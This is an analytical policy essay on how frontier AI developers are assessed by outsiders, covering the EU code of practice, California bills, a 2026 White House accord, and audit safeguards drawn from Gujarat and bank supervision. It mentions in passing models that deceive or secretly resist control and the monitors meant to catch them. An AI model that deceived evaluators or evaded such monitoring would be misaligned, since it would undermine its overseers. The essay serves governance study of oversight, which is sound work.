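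Another complaint was that the panel had played down disagreement, which its task includes documenting. This is partly right. The panel listed seven areas where it could not yet draw confident conclusions, including AI's effects on jobs and the risk of deliberately created pandemics, but it did not show where its members disagreed or what each side argued. If 30 members thought a risk serious and ten thought it exaggerated, "broad consensus" would hide a difference that matters to a government deciding how much to spend on that risk.

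Tucker and colleagues also found the panel inconsistent for warning about developers assessing themselves while relying heavily on evidence from developers and organisations close to them. The panel could hardly avoid such evidence, for the same reason Bengio's writers can't, but it could have marked which findings depend on it. Tucker and colleagues also asked whether governments filter the panel's text, as they do at the IPCC. The panel states that it had full discretion over the content, and its rules don't require governments to approve the text. Governments can, however, question its co-chairs in the General Assembly up to twice a year.

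The two international reports are not fully independent of each other. Bengio co-chairs the UN panel with the journalist Maria Ressa, and two other members, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, were senior advisers on the 2026 International AI Safety Report. The panel also cites that report, including for the claim that policymakers must choose between deciding now on too little evidence and waiting for more, perhaps until it is too late. When the two reports agree, a government should give their agreement somewhat more weight than one report alone, but much less than two independent reports.

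The panel plans its first comprehensive report for 2027, according to the United Nations (2026). That year, the General Assembly will also review the agreement that led to the panel and may decide whether the panel's terms of reference should continue. Governments can't edit the panel's text, but its members will finish the report knowing that governments could soon change or end its mandate.

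## Lobbying over what must be assessed, and by whom

The General Assembly kept military AI out of the UN panel's reports by excluding it from the panel's mandate, months before the panel had any members. A law or code of practice can limit reports on companies' models in the same way, by settling which risks a report must cover, whether an outsider has to test the model, what the company may keep secret and who gets the full text. A company that lobbies successfully on one of these points doesn't have to ask an assessor for cuts later, and the result applies to every report written under the rule.

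Suppose a draft rule requires developers to check whether their models discriminate on a large scale, and the final rule makes this check optional. A developer can then leave out of its report a test in which its model rejected qualified job applicants because of their names. The report will still meet the rule, and readers will not see that anything is missing.

Companies have every right to lobby over rules, and their objections are often useful because they know which requirements they can meet. But the effect of lobbying is hard to trace. When drafters delete a clause after a company objects to it, they may have done so because of the objection, because a lawyer thought the clause went beyond the parent law, or because they changed their minds.

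### Three versions of the EU code

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, roughly those large enough to affect the EU market or society as a whole. The European Commission appointed outside experts, including Bengio, to lead the drafting of a code of practice that sets out the details. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's website about the Act, those who wrote the chapter on safety and security describe themselves as independent, with experience in industry, academia and policymaking.

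Signing the code is voluntary, but regulators presume that companies that sign and follow it comply with the parts of the Act it covers. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggested that the code might also shape expectations outside Europe. Even companies that did not plan to sign therefore had reason to care about its wording.

The table compares two drafts with the final text of 10 July 2025.

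| Version | Outside testing before release | Risks every signatory must assess |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Independent expert assessment, in general terms | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; automated AI research; manipulation; large-scale discrimination |
| Third draft, March 2025 | Outside risk assessments, including model evaluations, unless the model is sufficiently safe | Cyberattacks; the same four kinds of weapon; loss of control; manipulation |
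| Final text, July 2025 | Outside model evaluations, with two exceptions | The same as in the third draft |

The duty to use outsiders survived, but between March and July it narrowed from risk assessment to model evaluation. A model evaluation can measure how well a model carries out cyberattacks. A risk assessment would also cover whether the company's monitoring is good enough to stop them, and the final code leaves that judgement to the company.

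According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), the final text requires evaluators to have relevant expertise and companies to give them adequate access, for example to a model's chain of thought and to the versions with the fewest safeguards. A company can skip outside evaluation if it has already shown that the model is comparably safe, or if it can't find a qualified evaluator after reasonable efforts.

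The exception for companies that can't find an evaluator could matter a lot while evaluators are scarce. Suppose a company insists on a right to cut anything non-public, and three evaluators turn it down for that reason. The company could truthfully report that it had found nobody, and the EU's AI Office would have to decide whether searching on those terms was a reasonable effort.

The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) also dropped key performance indicators, which are measures of whether a company has kept a commitment. Its chairs said they had sharpened the reporting commitments instead. Removing the indicators could still make it harder for assessors to find that a company failed to keep a commitment. An assessor can more easily show that a company broke a promise to report 95% of incidents within five days than that it failed to report them "promptly".

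*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) describes considerable tension over whether the code's list of risks should concentrate on extreme dangers or give equal weight to others, such as threats to fundamental rights. The final text is a compromise. It names fundamental rights among five broad areas for companies to consider, but the four risks it specifies barely touch on them. Companies gained a shorter list of compulsory subjects, but others also had reason to want one. A specialist in biological weapons, for example, might fear that a long list would leave a company's testers too little time for each risk.

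### What companies asked for in Brussels

CCIA, the trade association that had wanted industry seats on the UN panel, complained in March 2025 that the third draft of the code still contained burdensome external risk assessments and that its transparency duties threatened trade secrets. The final text narrowed the external assessments but kept them, and CCIA still called the code a disproportionate burden.

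Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, called the code's requirements unworkable in February, and Meta refused to sign the final version. In early July a group of European companies that included Mistral and Airbus asked for a two-year pause in important parts of the Act. The Commission rejected the request that month, but in November 2025 it proposed a delay of up to 16 months for the Act's rules on high-risk AI systems, which were among those the companies had wanted paused. Mistral signed the code despite its objections. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon also signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so the duty to use outside evaluators was evidently not its main objection.

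Industry therefore got some of what it wanted on outside assessment. The narrower duty matches CCIA's complaint, but that doesn't prove CCIA's lobbying caused the change. The IPCC publishes governments' comments alongside its drafts, and similar records would have helped show whether it did.

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate influence, argued in *Coded for Privileged Access* (April 2025) that the largest developers had better access to the drafters than everyone else. Developers could attend dedicated workshops with the chairs, while most other participants had to make their case in much larger meetings.

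The European Commission had publicly announced the workshops in its notice on the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which offered dedicated sessions to model developers and to representatives of member states. The Commission added that everyone in the drafting process could join the working-group discussions, and that the chairs planned further workshops for civil society and for businesses that build on the models.

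This answers the charge of secrecy better than the charge of unequal access. Nearly 1,000 people and organisations had joined the process. If they shared a two-hour meeting equally, each would get about seven seconds, whereas 15 developers in a workshop of the same length would get eight minutes each. Some imbalance is reasonable, since only developers can explain whether a proposed test would work on their systems, but they have no special knowledge of whether discrimination belongs on the list.

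Still, anyone could read the EU's drafts and object to them, while only a few companies could do so with the White House's testing framework, which Fortune covers in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026).

### California's lost audit clause

In August 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by Senator Scott Wiener covering AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. From 2026, it would have required developers of these models to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they were complying with the law. Developers would have had to publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report and let the state's attorney general see the full text. They would have chosen and paid their auditors, as borrowers do with rating agencies, but a state agency would have written binding rules for the audits.

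OpenAI opposed the bill, arguing that the federal government should regulate frontier AI and that a state law could drive engineers out of California. Google and Meta also opposed it. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz warned of harm to start-ups and open models. Anthropic asked for amendments, obtained several, and then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

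This public argument was mostly about liability, open models and which level of government should act, so it is weak evidence of what each company thought about audits. Newsom vetoed the bill that September without citing the audits. He objected that it singled out large, expensive models and could give the public a false sense of security about smaller ones.

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, was milder from the start. The July 2025 version would not have required yearly audits until 2030, and legislators removed the audit requirement before passing the bill in September. The California Chamber of Commerce and other business groups had opposed the bill. OpenAI had asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they signed the EU's code or agreed to federal testing, while Anthropic endorsed the bill. These positions do not show who got the audit requirement removed.

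The surviving provisions require large developers to explain publicly how they use outside assessors and to report, for each new frontier model, how far those assessors were involved. A company could lawfully report no involvement. It may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but it must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the original text for five years.

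*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), defends the general approach of SB 53, under which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check their claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. This approach gives lawmakers information without mandating methods that may soon be out of date. But without an auditor, officials depend more on incident reports, whistleblowers and the companies' own documents. The report itself says California needs to strengthen its system for evaluation and assessment.

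The report also discloses that one of its writers, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, is now at Anthropic, and that an adviser, Dean Ball, is at OpenAI. Another writer has joined the California emergency office that receives incident reports under SB 53. All three moved after finishing their work on the report. The moves show that few people can write such rules and that companies and regulators recruit from the same group, but they aren't evidence that anyone shaped the report for a future employer.

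### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI promised the US government that they would use outside auditors. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control in the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI:

- internal controls that monitor models' capabilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks and unintended hacking
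- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same thing
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from the teams and the auditors and makes sure the company fixes problems

The companies had to set their own dates until December, when they agreed deadlines with the administration's AI task force. They are to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. Each company "will aim" to have its board committee meet by that date to review compliance, according to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

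Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that there is no deadline for finishing an audit. METR needed eleven weeks at Anthropic to study one question. An auditor hired at the end of December will probably have little to tell a board committee in January, so the first review may rest mainly on reports from the companies' own teams.

The companies choose and hire the auditors and receive their reports. Under the Accord, neither the government nor the public has a right to the full text, and a committee that gets an unfavorable report can deal with it privately. A borrower that pays for its own credit rating is in a similar position, except that investors see the rating.

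The Accord also leaves "independent" undefined. *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) gives the example of a firm that helps design a developer's controls, agrees to a narrow audit of them and then issues a favourable report. Eleven days before the signing, the AI Evaluator Forum had asked companies to exclude embedded evaluators that do other significant business with them or accept payment contingent on their findings, but the Accord does not rule out either practice.

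Desai runs a company that sells such assessments, so stricter qualifications could bring it customers. Another auditor argued in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) that a credible market protects careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. Both clearly have a commercial interest, but the history of credit ratings supports them, because agencies eased their standards when they feared losing deals to rivals.

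Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that President Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' self-policing. The administration announced no means of enforcement. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called the Accord a start. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) called the Accord "in many ways a positive step" and saw a path towards a standard for self-regulation.

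The new pledge is more specific than the voluntary commitments seven companies gave President Biden in 2023, since it at least sets a deadline for hiring someone and names a recipient for the findings. Some of the 2023 commitments called for outside oversight without saying who would audit the companies or hold them accountable, as O'Brien and Miller reported for the Associated Press.

The table compares the main rules on outside assessment.

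| Rule | Must an outsider assess? | Who chooses the outsider? | Who can get the full text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code (2025) | Yes, for model evaluations, with exceptions | The company | The AI Office gets the company's own report on the model, including the results |
| SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | Yes, every year | The company, under state rules | The attorney general |
| SB 53 (2025) | No | The company, if it uses one | Nobody has a general right to an outsider's report |
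| White House Accord (2026) | Yes, by voluntary promise | The company | A committee of the company's board |

The rules also differ on which risks must be assessed. The EU's code requires an assessment of manipulation, but the Accord doesn't name it as a risk. Trump's June executive order on testing new models is narrower still. *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (Hickok, 2026) describes it as a cybersecurity measure on its face. Tests of hacking skills could miss a model that is unusually good at deceiving voters.

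### Evaluators in the bills before Congress

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that safety claims about AI still rest entirely on companies' own tests or on vendors the companies select. This is an overstatement, since academics and UK AISI also publish findings, but the description fits the Accord well.

Three proposals in Congress, none of which is law, would give the government a larger role. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

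The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, departs furthest from the Accord because it would place government evaluators inside AI companies. The companies could no longer pick a sympathetic assessor or dismiss a critical one. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, which would leave more room to dispute what counts as a failure.

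If government employees did the evaluations, a developer couldn't threaten to switch to another evaluator, but an administration could press those employees to go easy on a company it favoured or hard on one it disfavoured. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start, and companies could lobby over the details during that time.

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has publicly gone further than the Accord. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) called for compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories and government power to block risky training. These proposals overlap with the bills but are not an endorsement of any particular one. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed Amodei's earlier call for a slowdown, but that is little evidence of whether they would accept evaluators chosen by the government.

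Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". The worry is that large companies will support rules that only they can afford. That is a fair reason to look closely at who would have to comply, but a weaker reason to reject evaluators at the largest companies, since those companies would bear the burden themselves.

### The industry case against compulsory audits

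AI auditors have nothing comparable to accounting standards, which took decades to develop, for deciding whether a model might secretly resist control. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it notoriously difficult to build evaluations that measure what assessors want to measure, and finds little agreement on the key risks. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* reports that AI systems are also changing faster than the methods for testing them. If a law required audits now, auditors might settle on checklists they could defend in court, and companies would then train models and write policies to satisfy the checklists.

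This is a good argument against writing particular tests into law. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) instead often requires methods that are at least state of the art, unless a company can conclusively rule out the risk with a less advanced one. The standard can then rise as methods improve, though companies and regulators will argue over what the state of the art is. Immature methods are also a problem for the assessments that companies already publish themselves. An outsider can still help readers by reporting that nobody can measure something reliably.

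Cost is a serious objection for small developers. A $2 million audit would take 10% of the revenue of a company with sales of $20 million, but 0.004% for one with sales of $50 billion. Lawmakers can deal with this by exempting small companies, as California did when it limited SB 53's main duties to developers with revenue above $500 million. The shortage of skilled evaluators is harder to fix. If a law required routine audits of every large developer, the few good evaluators would have less time to look for dangers nobody has thought of.

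Companies also have a particular reason to worry about trade secrets when audits are compulsory. A company that chooses its own evaluator can refuse one that works for a competitor, but a company under a legal duty may have few alternatives. An auditor with several clients would learn how rival developers train their models, and could carry ideas between them without copying any documents. Contracts can ban this, but the auditor would still remember the ideas. That supports strict rules on staff who move between clients, but it doesn't show that the results should be kept from a regulator. SB 1047 would have removed trade secrets from the public copy of an audit report and left them in the attorney general's copy.

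A bad audit could be worse than none if customers and officials relax because a company has passed. Suppose 20% of developers have seriously inadequate controls, and a weak audit passes 98% of the good developers and 90% of the bad ones. About 19% of the developers that pass will have inadequate controls, so passing is almost no evidence that a developer's controls are adequate, but many customers will trust a certificate more than it warrants. A better audit that passed the same share of good developers but only 20% of the bad ones would cut the 19% to about 5%.

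Critics of the industry also worry that audits can give false comfort. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could "do more to protect AI companies than people". But false comfort is most likely when an audit has a narrow scope, a lenient auditor and a report that outsiders can't read. A company that opposes a strict audit law on these grounds has the same reason to object to the Accord it has signed.

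## Rules that protect an assessor's findings

Under the White House Accord, AI companies choose and hire their own auditors. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat did the same for years. An experiment there provides the best evidence on how much new rules can make such auditors more honest.

### The Gujarat experiment

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court ordered heavily polluting plants to hire an outside auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. On paper, the system had safeguards: the regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its licence. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000, so auditors were evidently skipping some of the measurements.

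Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to try a different system at 473 plants over two years. They randomly chose about half of the plants and made four changes there:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- They paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900) from a central fund.
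- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how well their readings matched the repeat readings. It ranged from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter of auditors to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

At the plants that kept the old system, 29% of auditors' readings falsely showed pollution within the legal limit. Many were just under it, where they would look plausible. The new rules cut such false passes by 23 percentage points, or about 80%.

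Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully at the plants with the new rules. The improvement therefore didn't depend on replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

The plants' average emissions also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants cut theirs. Those plants faced the greatest risk from an accurate report, since the regulator kept its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit.

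Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they couldn't measure what each contributed, though they had weaker evidence that paying auditors for accuracy helped by itself. They argue that the parts depend on one another. If plants still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency brings in work even when somebody rechecks a few readings. If nobody rechecks, an auditor can take both the higher fee and a bribe.

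### What AI could borrow

The first change is probthe most useful to copy, because it stops a company from replacing an assessor it dislikes. A public body could achieve much of this by appointing the assessor, but a lottery would also stop that body from favouring particular companies. However, only a few organisations can assess a frontier developer, and some will have conflicts of interest or lack the right skills. Companies would also want a right to object on security grounds, which they could misuse. For example, a company that can reject two of five candidates can remove the two strictest before the lottery.

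Central payment needs a source of money that the companies don't control. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that frontier developers pay into a common fund, with their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, providing the first instalment. No single company could punish an assessor by withholding a fee, but the companies together could let the fund shrink after a year of harsh reports, so a compulsory levy would be safer. The Federation of American Scientists has proposed a clearinghouse that would accredit evaluators as well as fund them. This is closer to the Gujarat system, but it would give companies a reason to lobby over who gets accredited.

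Rechecks are harder to apply to AI assessments. In Gujarat, one team could cover up to 15 plants a year. If it falsified one reading at each plant and inspectors repeated a fifth of all readings, they would recheck at least one false reading 96% of the time. An AI assessor may write only two major reports a year. If it softened both and someone rechecked a fifth of reports, neither would be rechecked 64% of the time, so nearly every report would need a recheck.

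The second team in Gujarat also measured the same pollutants at the same places with the same methods. AI assessors can repeat each other's measurements in a similar way for a narrow result, such as how often an attack gets past a model's safeguards. For a judgement such as "catastrophic risk is low", the nearest equivalent is for a second assessor to read the same evidence and write a conclusion before seeing the first assessor's. If the two disagree, readers learn that the evidence is ambiguous, but not which assessor is right.

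Paying assessors for the accuracy of their broad judgements would be a mistake, because there is no agreed way to measure that accuracy. Paying them a bonus for agreeing with other assessors instead would reward them for repeating the conventional view.

The fall in pollution also depended on a regulator that punished bad results. AI companies seldom face such a regulator, and the Belfer Center study found only one case in which an adverse finding led to binding action. More honest reports might therefore change AI companies' behaviour less than they changed that of Gujarat's factories.

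### The AI Evaluator Forum's conditions

Assessors have tried to set some rules for themselves. In December 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of outside evaluators that Transluce founded and chairs, published AEF-1, which Transluce's *Governance* describes as a standard and checklist for independent third-party evaluations. Assessors can also use it to document the conditions they worked under, which can help readers see weak terms. Adopting the standard evidently doesn't guarantee strong terms. METR's Frontier Risk Report was among its early uses, and METR still let companies leave that exercise silently.

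The AI Evaluator Forum went further in its September 2026 letter, which sets five minimum conditions for embedded evaluators and cites AEF-1 as an example of terms that should become standard. The table applies the five conditions to Transluce's pilot at OpenAI, announced eight weeks later.

| The Forum's condition | Terms of Transluce's pilot | What full compliance would change |
|---|---|---|
| Independence: editorial control, no ownership by or other significant business with a developer, no reward that depends on findings | Editorial control and no payment; OpenAI supplies computing power, devices and workspace | Little |
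| Several assessors with different expertise, who can report where they disagree | OpenAI has agreements with four assessors | OpenAI would encourage them to publish disagreements with each other and with its staff |
| Openness about methods, access and findings, with time-limited redaction for a few critical interests | OpenAI can seek redaction of any non-public information; Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models | Transluce could publish findings on internal models, minus details that OpenAI had a listed reason to remove |
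| Protection from retaliation, including lawsuits and loss of funding | None among the published terms | OpenAI would have to offer reasonable protection against retaliatory lawsuits |
| Access equal to that of senior staff who do similar assessments | A handful of models and selected records; OpenAI decides on further requests | Transluce could see whatever OpenAI's own risk assessors see, apart from customers' data |

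The third condition would make the biggest difference to the public. Transluce chief executive Jacob Steinhardt and two of his colleagues had signed the letter in a personal capacity, but Transluce still accepted weaker terms. It may have been right, since even a limited pilot can reveal something that a refusal would not. But OpenAI could decline the Forum's conditions and still get a respected assessor.

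The Forum's conditions would have mattered more for Anthropic's agreement with Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that each firm expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in capacity for such work. The two firms also have a joint business, so a ban on other significant business would probably exclude Accenture unless it gave up one of these roles. Anthropic fairly points out in the same announcement that nobody has settled how to fund independent evaluation, and few nonprofits could find $1 billion.

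### Gaps in the conflict rules

Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that AEF-1 is too easy to satisfy. Its employment check, Bak-Coleman says, misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 requires disclosure of ownership by a competitor but doesn't expressly bar control by one, is lenient about family and friends, lets donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies, and can't deal with an assessor's hope of being invited back.

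To show how these gaps could combine, Bak-Coleman imagines an AI company founded by a brother and sister with money from their father. The brother gives his shares to his sister and leaves to start an evaluation organisation, which the father's charity funds. While he is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a job at four times his salary.

Some of these gaps are easy to close. The Forum's letter already opposes ownership or governance of evaluators by frontier developers. A cooling-off period would deal with most job offers by making assessors wait before joining a company they had judged. American law generally requires senior bank examiners to wait a year before working for a bank they examined. Apollo Research removes anyone with a financial interest in a company from that company's evaluation.

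These rules make it harder to recruit assessors. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) discuss cooling-off periods and rotating evaluators between reviews, but warn that excluding everyone with past ties to a developer would be impractical when so few people have the skills. They expect disclosure and case-by-case management to matter more. That is sensible for old jobs and friendships, but less convincing for a job offer that arrives during an assessment, because a reader who learns of the offer still can't tell how much it influenced the report.

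Donors are a difficult case because assessors that refuse fees from developers depend more on donations. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for the pilot and publishes an Independence and Transparency Policy, and METR has a rule against taking money from developers. An assessor could also publish a list of its large donors' holdings in AI companies, though some donors would object.

Disclosure can't remove the conflict of interest created by an assessor's hope of future access. Every assessor that a company can decline to invite back has this conflict, and declaring it doesn't make another invitation less valuable to them.

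### Claims fixed in advance

A company can also protect itself from an independent assessor by keeping the question the assessor must answer vague. In its principles for embedded evaluations, Apollo Research proposes building each assessment around the developer's own safety claims. The evaluator would try to verify or falsify those claims, then report on them publicly.

Transluce's report on OpenAI's alignment evaluations, for example, could describe strengths and weaknesses and still leave readers unsure whether the result was good. If OpenAI had first claimed that its evaluations detect at least nine in ten cases of deception in a given kind of task, Transluce could report that the evidence supported the claim, contradicted it or was insufficient.

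A developer can get round this by making claims too modest to fail, such as "Our monitors detect some attempts at deception," which would be true of almost any monitor. It can also agree to an ambitious claim and then withhold the records needed to test it. An agreement would be harder to evade if it listed the necessary records beside each claim. Charnock and colleagues would go further and have developers grant every additional request unless they give the evaluator a specific reason for refusing.

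If these protections fail, it still helps an assessor to have the right to disclose the conditions it worked under. Apollo Research got OpenAI to agree that it could publicly explain the limits on its pilot. This right doesn't give Apollo access to more records, but it makes withholding them more embarrassing for OpenAI.

### A deadline for corrections

Companies need to see a draft to correct it, but they don't need much time or a say in its wording. EU law on credit ratings is a good model. An agency must tell the rated entity its rating and the main reasons at least one full working day before publication, so that the entity can point out factual errors. The minimum was 12 hours until the EU lengthened it in 2013.

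When S&P downgraded the United States in 2011, the Treasury found a large error in the agency's analysis within an afternoon. But an agency may need more time to reconsider its conclusion than the rated entity needs to find an error, and S&P left itself only a few hours.

One working day would be too short for a company to check a hundred-page technical AI report for errors. A week or two might be enough if the company had to identify each alleged error, supply evidence for the correction and keep requests for redaction separate. Charnock and colleagues recommend a time-limited review of this kind, with the evaluator keeping control of the text.

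Under such a rule, if Transluce confused two models, OpenAI could point out the mistake, and Transluce would check and correct it. OpenAI could also argue that "weak" was an unfair description of its tests, but Transluce could keep the word and publish on time. A company could still send 200 objections on the last afternoon or use the advance notice to publish a flattering account first. The assessor could answer late objections in a second version, but only a ban on early announcements would stop the company from publishing its account first.

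Companies sometimes want to be able to block the findings altogether. Charnock and colleagues consider an exit clause that would let a developer do this while the public still learned the purpose and dates of the assessment. This is much better than an exit with no disclosure, because readers can at least ask why there are no results. But it still lets a company hide an adverse finding, and Charnock and colleagues say evaluators need guarantees against this.

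### Publishing the exchange

Publishing a company's comments on a draft, along with the assessor's replies, would discourage requests that the company couldn't defend in public. The IPCC already does this with governments' comments. An AI assessment's log might record that the company asked to change "often failed" to "sometimes failed", that the assessor declined because the failure rate was 62%, and that the company also corrected two dates.

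The log would take time to prepare. Some comments would contain secrets, but the assessor could summarise those and publish the rest. An assessed party could most easily avoid the rule by telephoning, so the assessor would have to ignore any comment that it neither received in writing nor wrote down.

Assessors and companies could also publish how the company responds to the findings. Charnock and colleagues want developers to announce which recommendations they will adopt, explain why they reject any important ones, and report on their progress. This would address the silence that the Belfer Center study found after most significant adverse findings. A company might not do what it promised, so the assessor would need to test the fixes.

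### Somebody who can read everything

Redaction does less damage if somebody with authority over the company reads the full report. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, for example, will read Transluce's full findings. A board committee can act quickly and already has a duty of confidentiality, but a regulator or legislature is more independent. A legislature may struggle to get the text when the agreement between company and assessor doesn't provide for it, as the British parliamentary committee's attempt to see METR's report on Anthropic shows. Charnock and colleagues suggest taking concerns first to a senior employee responsible for safety, then to the board or a similar body, and then to a government body if serious concerns remain unresolved.

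Lawyers reasonably object to wider sharing because once a company hands over an incident report or board minutes, someone suing the company may be able to obtain them. American banking law addresses part of this problem by letting a bank give its supervisor a legally privileged document without losing the privilege against anyone else. Lawmakers could extend similar protection to AI companies that share records with an official assessor. This protection should not cover the underlying facts, or companies could shield awkward evidence from lawsuits by sending it to the assessor.

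### Protecting testers and employees

An assessor that fears a lawsuit may test less or write more cautiously. Charnock and colleagues propose a safe harbour, in which the developer promises not to take legal action over good-faith work within the agreed scope. Transluce's published terms contain no such promise. If they did, its staff could try to provoke a model into deception without worrying that OpenAI would later call the test a breach of contract.

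The main difficulty is defining the scope of the protection. If it is too narrow, an evaluator who follows an unexpected lead loses protection, but if it is too wide, it could excuse someone who copies customers' data. A contract doesn't protect researchers who have no agreement with the company, so they would need a general policy or a law.

Employees also need protection because their employer can dismiss them, as happened at OpenAI. California's SB 53 forbids large developers to retaliate against staff who work on serious safety risks and report certain dangers or violations. The law covers reports to the state's attorney general, federal authorities and some people inside the company. It doesn't list outside assessors such as METR, so an engineer who answers an assessor's questions frankly may have no protection under it.

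Legislators could add official assessors to that list. Companies would then worry, with some justification, that employees could pass on any secret and call it a safety concern. Limiting the protection to information relevant to an agreed assessment would address most of that worry. It would not have settled the OpenAI case by itself, because the company and the dismissed researchers disagree about what happened.

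### Access by law

A law can protect an assessor from losing its access, which a voluntary agreement can't do for long. Gyges complains that Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time, but an American bank can't do this to its examiners. Federal law lets examiners of national banks look into all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. According to Charnock and colleagues, examiners are continuously present at American banks with more than $500 billion in assets, and the nuclear regulator stations at least two resident inspectors at each power plant.

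METR and Redwood Research had no legal power to demand access when they investigated the Hugging Face incident at OpenAI. They had planned to spend two days on site, and OpenAI agreed to extra visits that brought the total to six days. But they could not query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. An examiner with legal powers could have insisted on both, if the model and data still existed.

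Meat inspectors have even more bargaining power. American companies can't slaughter animals for people to eat unless a federal inspector is present, so a company that shuts the inspector out has to stop work. A similar AI law could forbid developers from starting their largest training runs until an assessor had full access. This would be expensive if assessors were scarce, because one missing specialist could delay a project worth billions of dollars.

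Legislators have so far chosen milder measures. Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to hire an outside auditor every year to check that they follow its rules, but because the developer does the hiring, the auditor has much the same conflict of interest as the auditors in Gujarat. The SAFE AI Act's government evaluators would be closer to bank examiners.

Copying bank supervision completely would also deprive the public of assessors' findings, since American examiners' reports on individual banks are generally confidential. Confidentiality may make banks more candid, and it keeps a harsh report from starting a run on deposits. AI companies have no depositors, so the second reason for secrecy is weaker for them.

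The main objection to resident examiners is that they can come to see things as the company does. They work beside its staff for years, depend on them for explanations and may hope to join them. David Beim, a finance professor who reviewed the New York Federal Reserve's supervision at its request in 2009, found its staff too deferential to the banks they oversaw. Examiners can also find problems and fail to get them fixed. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that supervisors had not done enough to make the bank fix its problems quickly.

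Both cases show that legal access only gets examiners into a bank, though neither shows that banks would be safer without them. Charnock and colleagues suggest rotating evaluators, or having colleagues who don't work at the company review the findings. Rotation alone is weak protection, since Gujarat's auditors filed false reports despite a three-year limit. It is also difficult for a small organisation, because each new person has to learn the company's systems. A published deadline for fixing each serious problem would help more in cases like Silicon Valley Bank, because outsiders could see when the company missed it.

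### Evidence for each safeguard

In the table, "tested" means that an experiment measured an effect. "Used" means that somebody applies the safeguard or has agreed to, but there is no good evidence of how much it changes reports. A dash means that the safeguard does little at that stage.

| Safeguard | Choice and payment | Access and scope | Analysis | Draft and redaction | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
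| Assigned assessors, central payment, rechecks and accuracy pay | Tested (Gujarat) | – | Tested (Gujarat) | – | Tested (Gujarat) |
| Conflict rules and cooling-off periods | Used (banks, AI) | – | Used (banks, AI) | – | – |
| Safety claims fixed in advance | – | Proposed | Proposed | – | – |
| Disclosure of conditions | – | Used (AI) | – | Used (AI) | – |
| Short review for factual errors | – | – | – | Used (EU ratings) | – |
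| Published comments and replies | – | – | – | Used (IPCC) | Proposed |
| Full report to a trusted reader | – | – | – | Used (Transluce) | Used (Transluce) |
| Safe harbour for assessors | – | Proposed | Proposed | – | Proposed |
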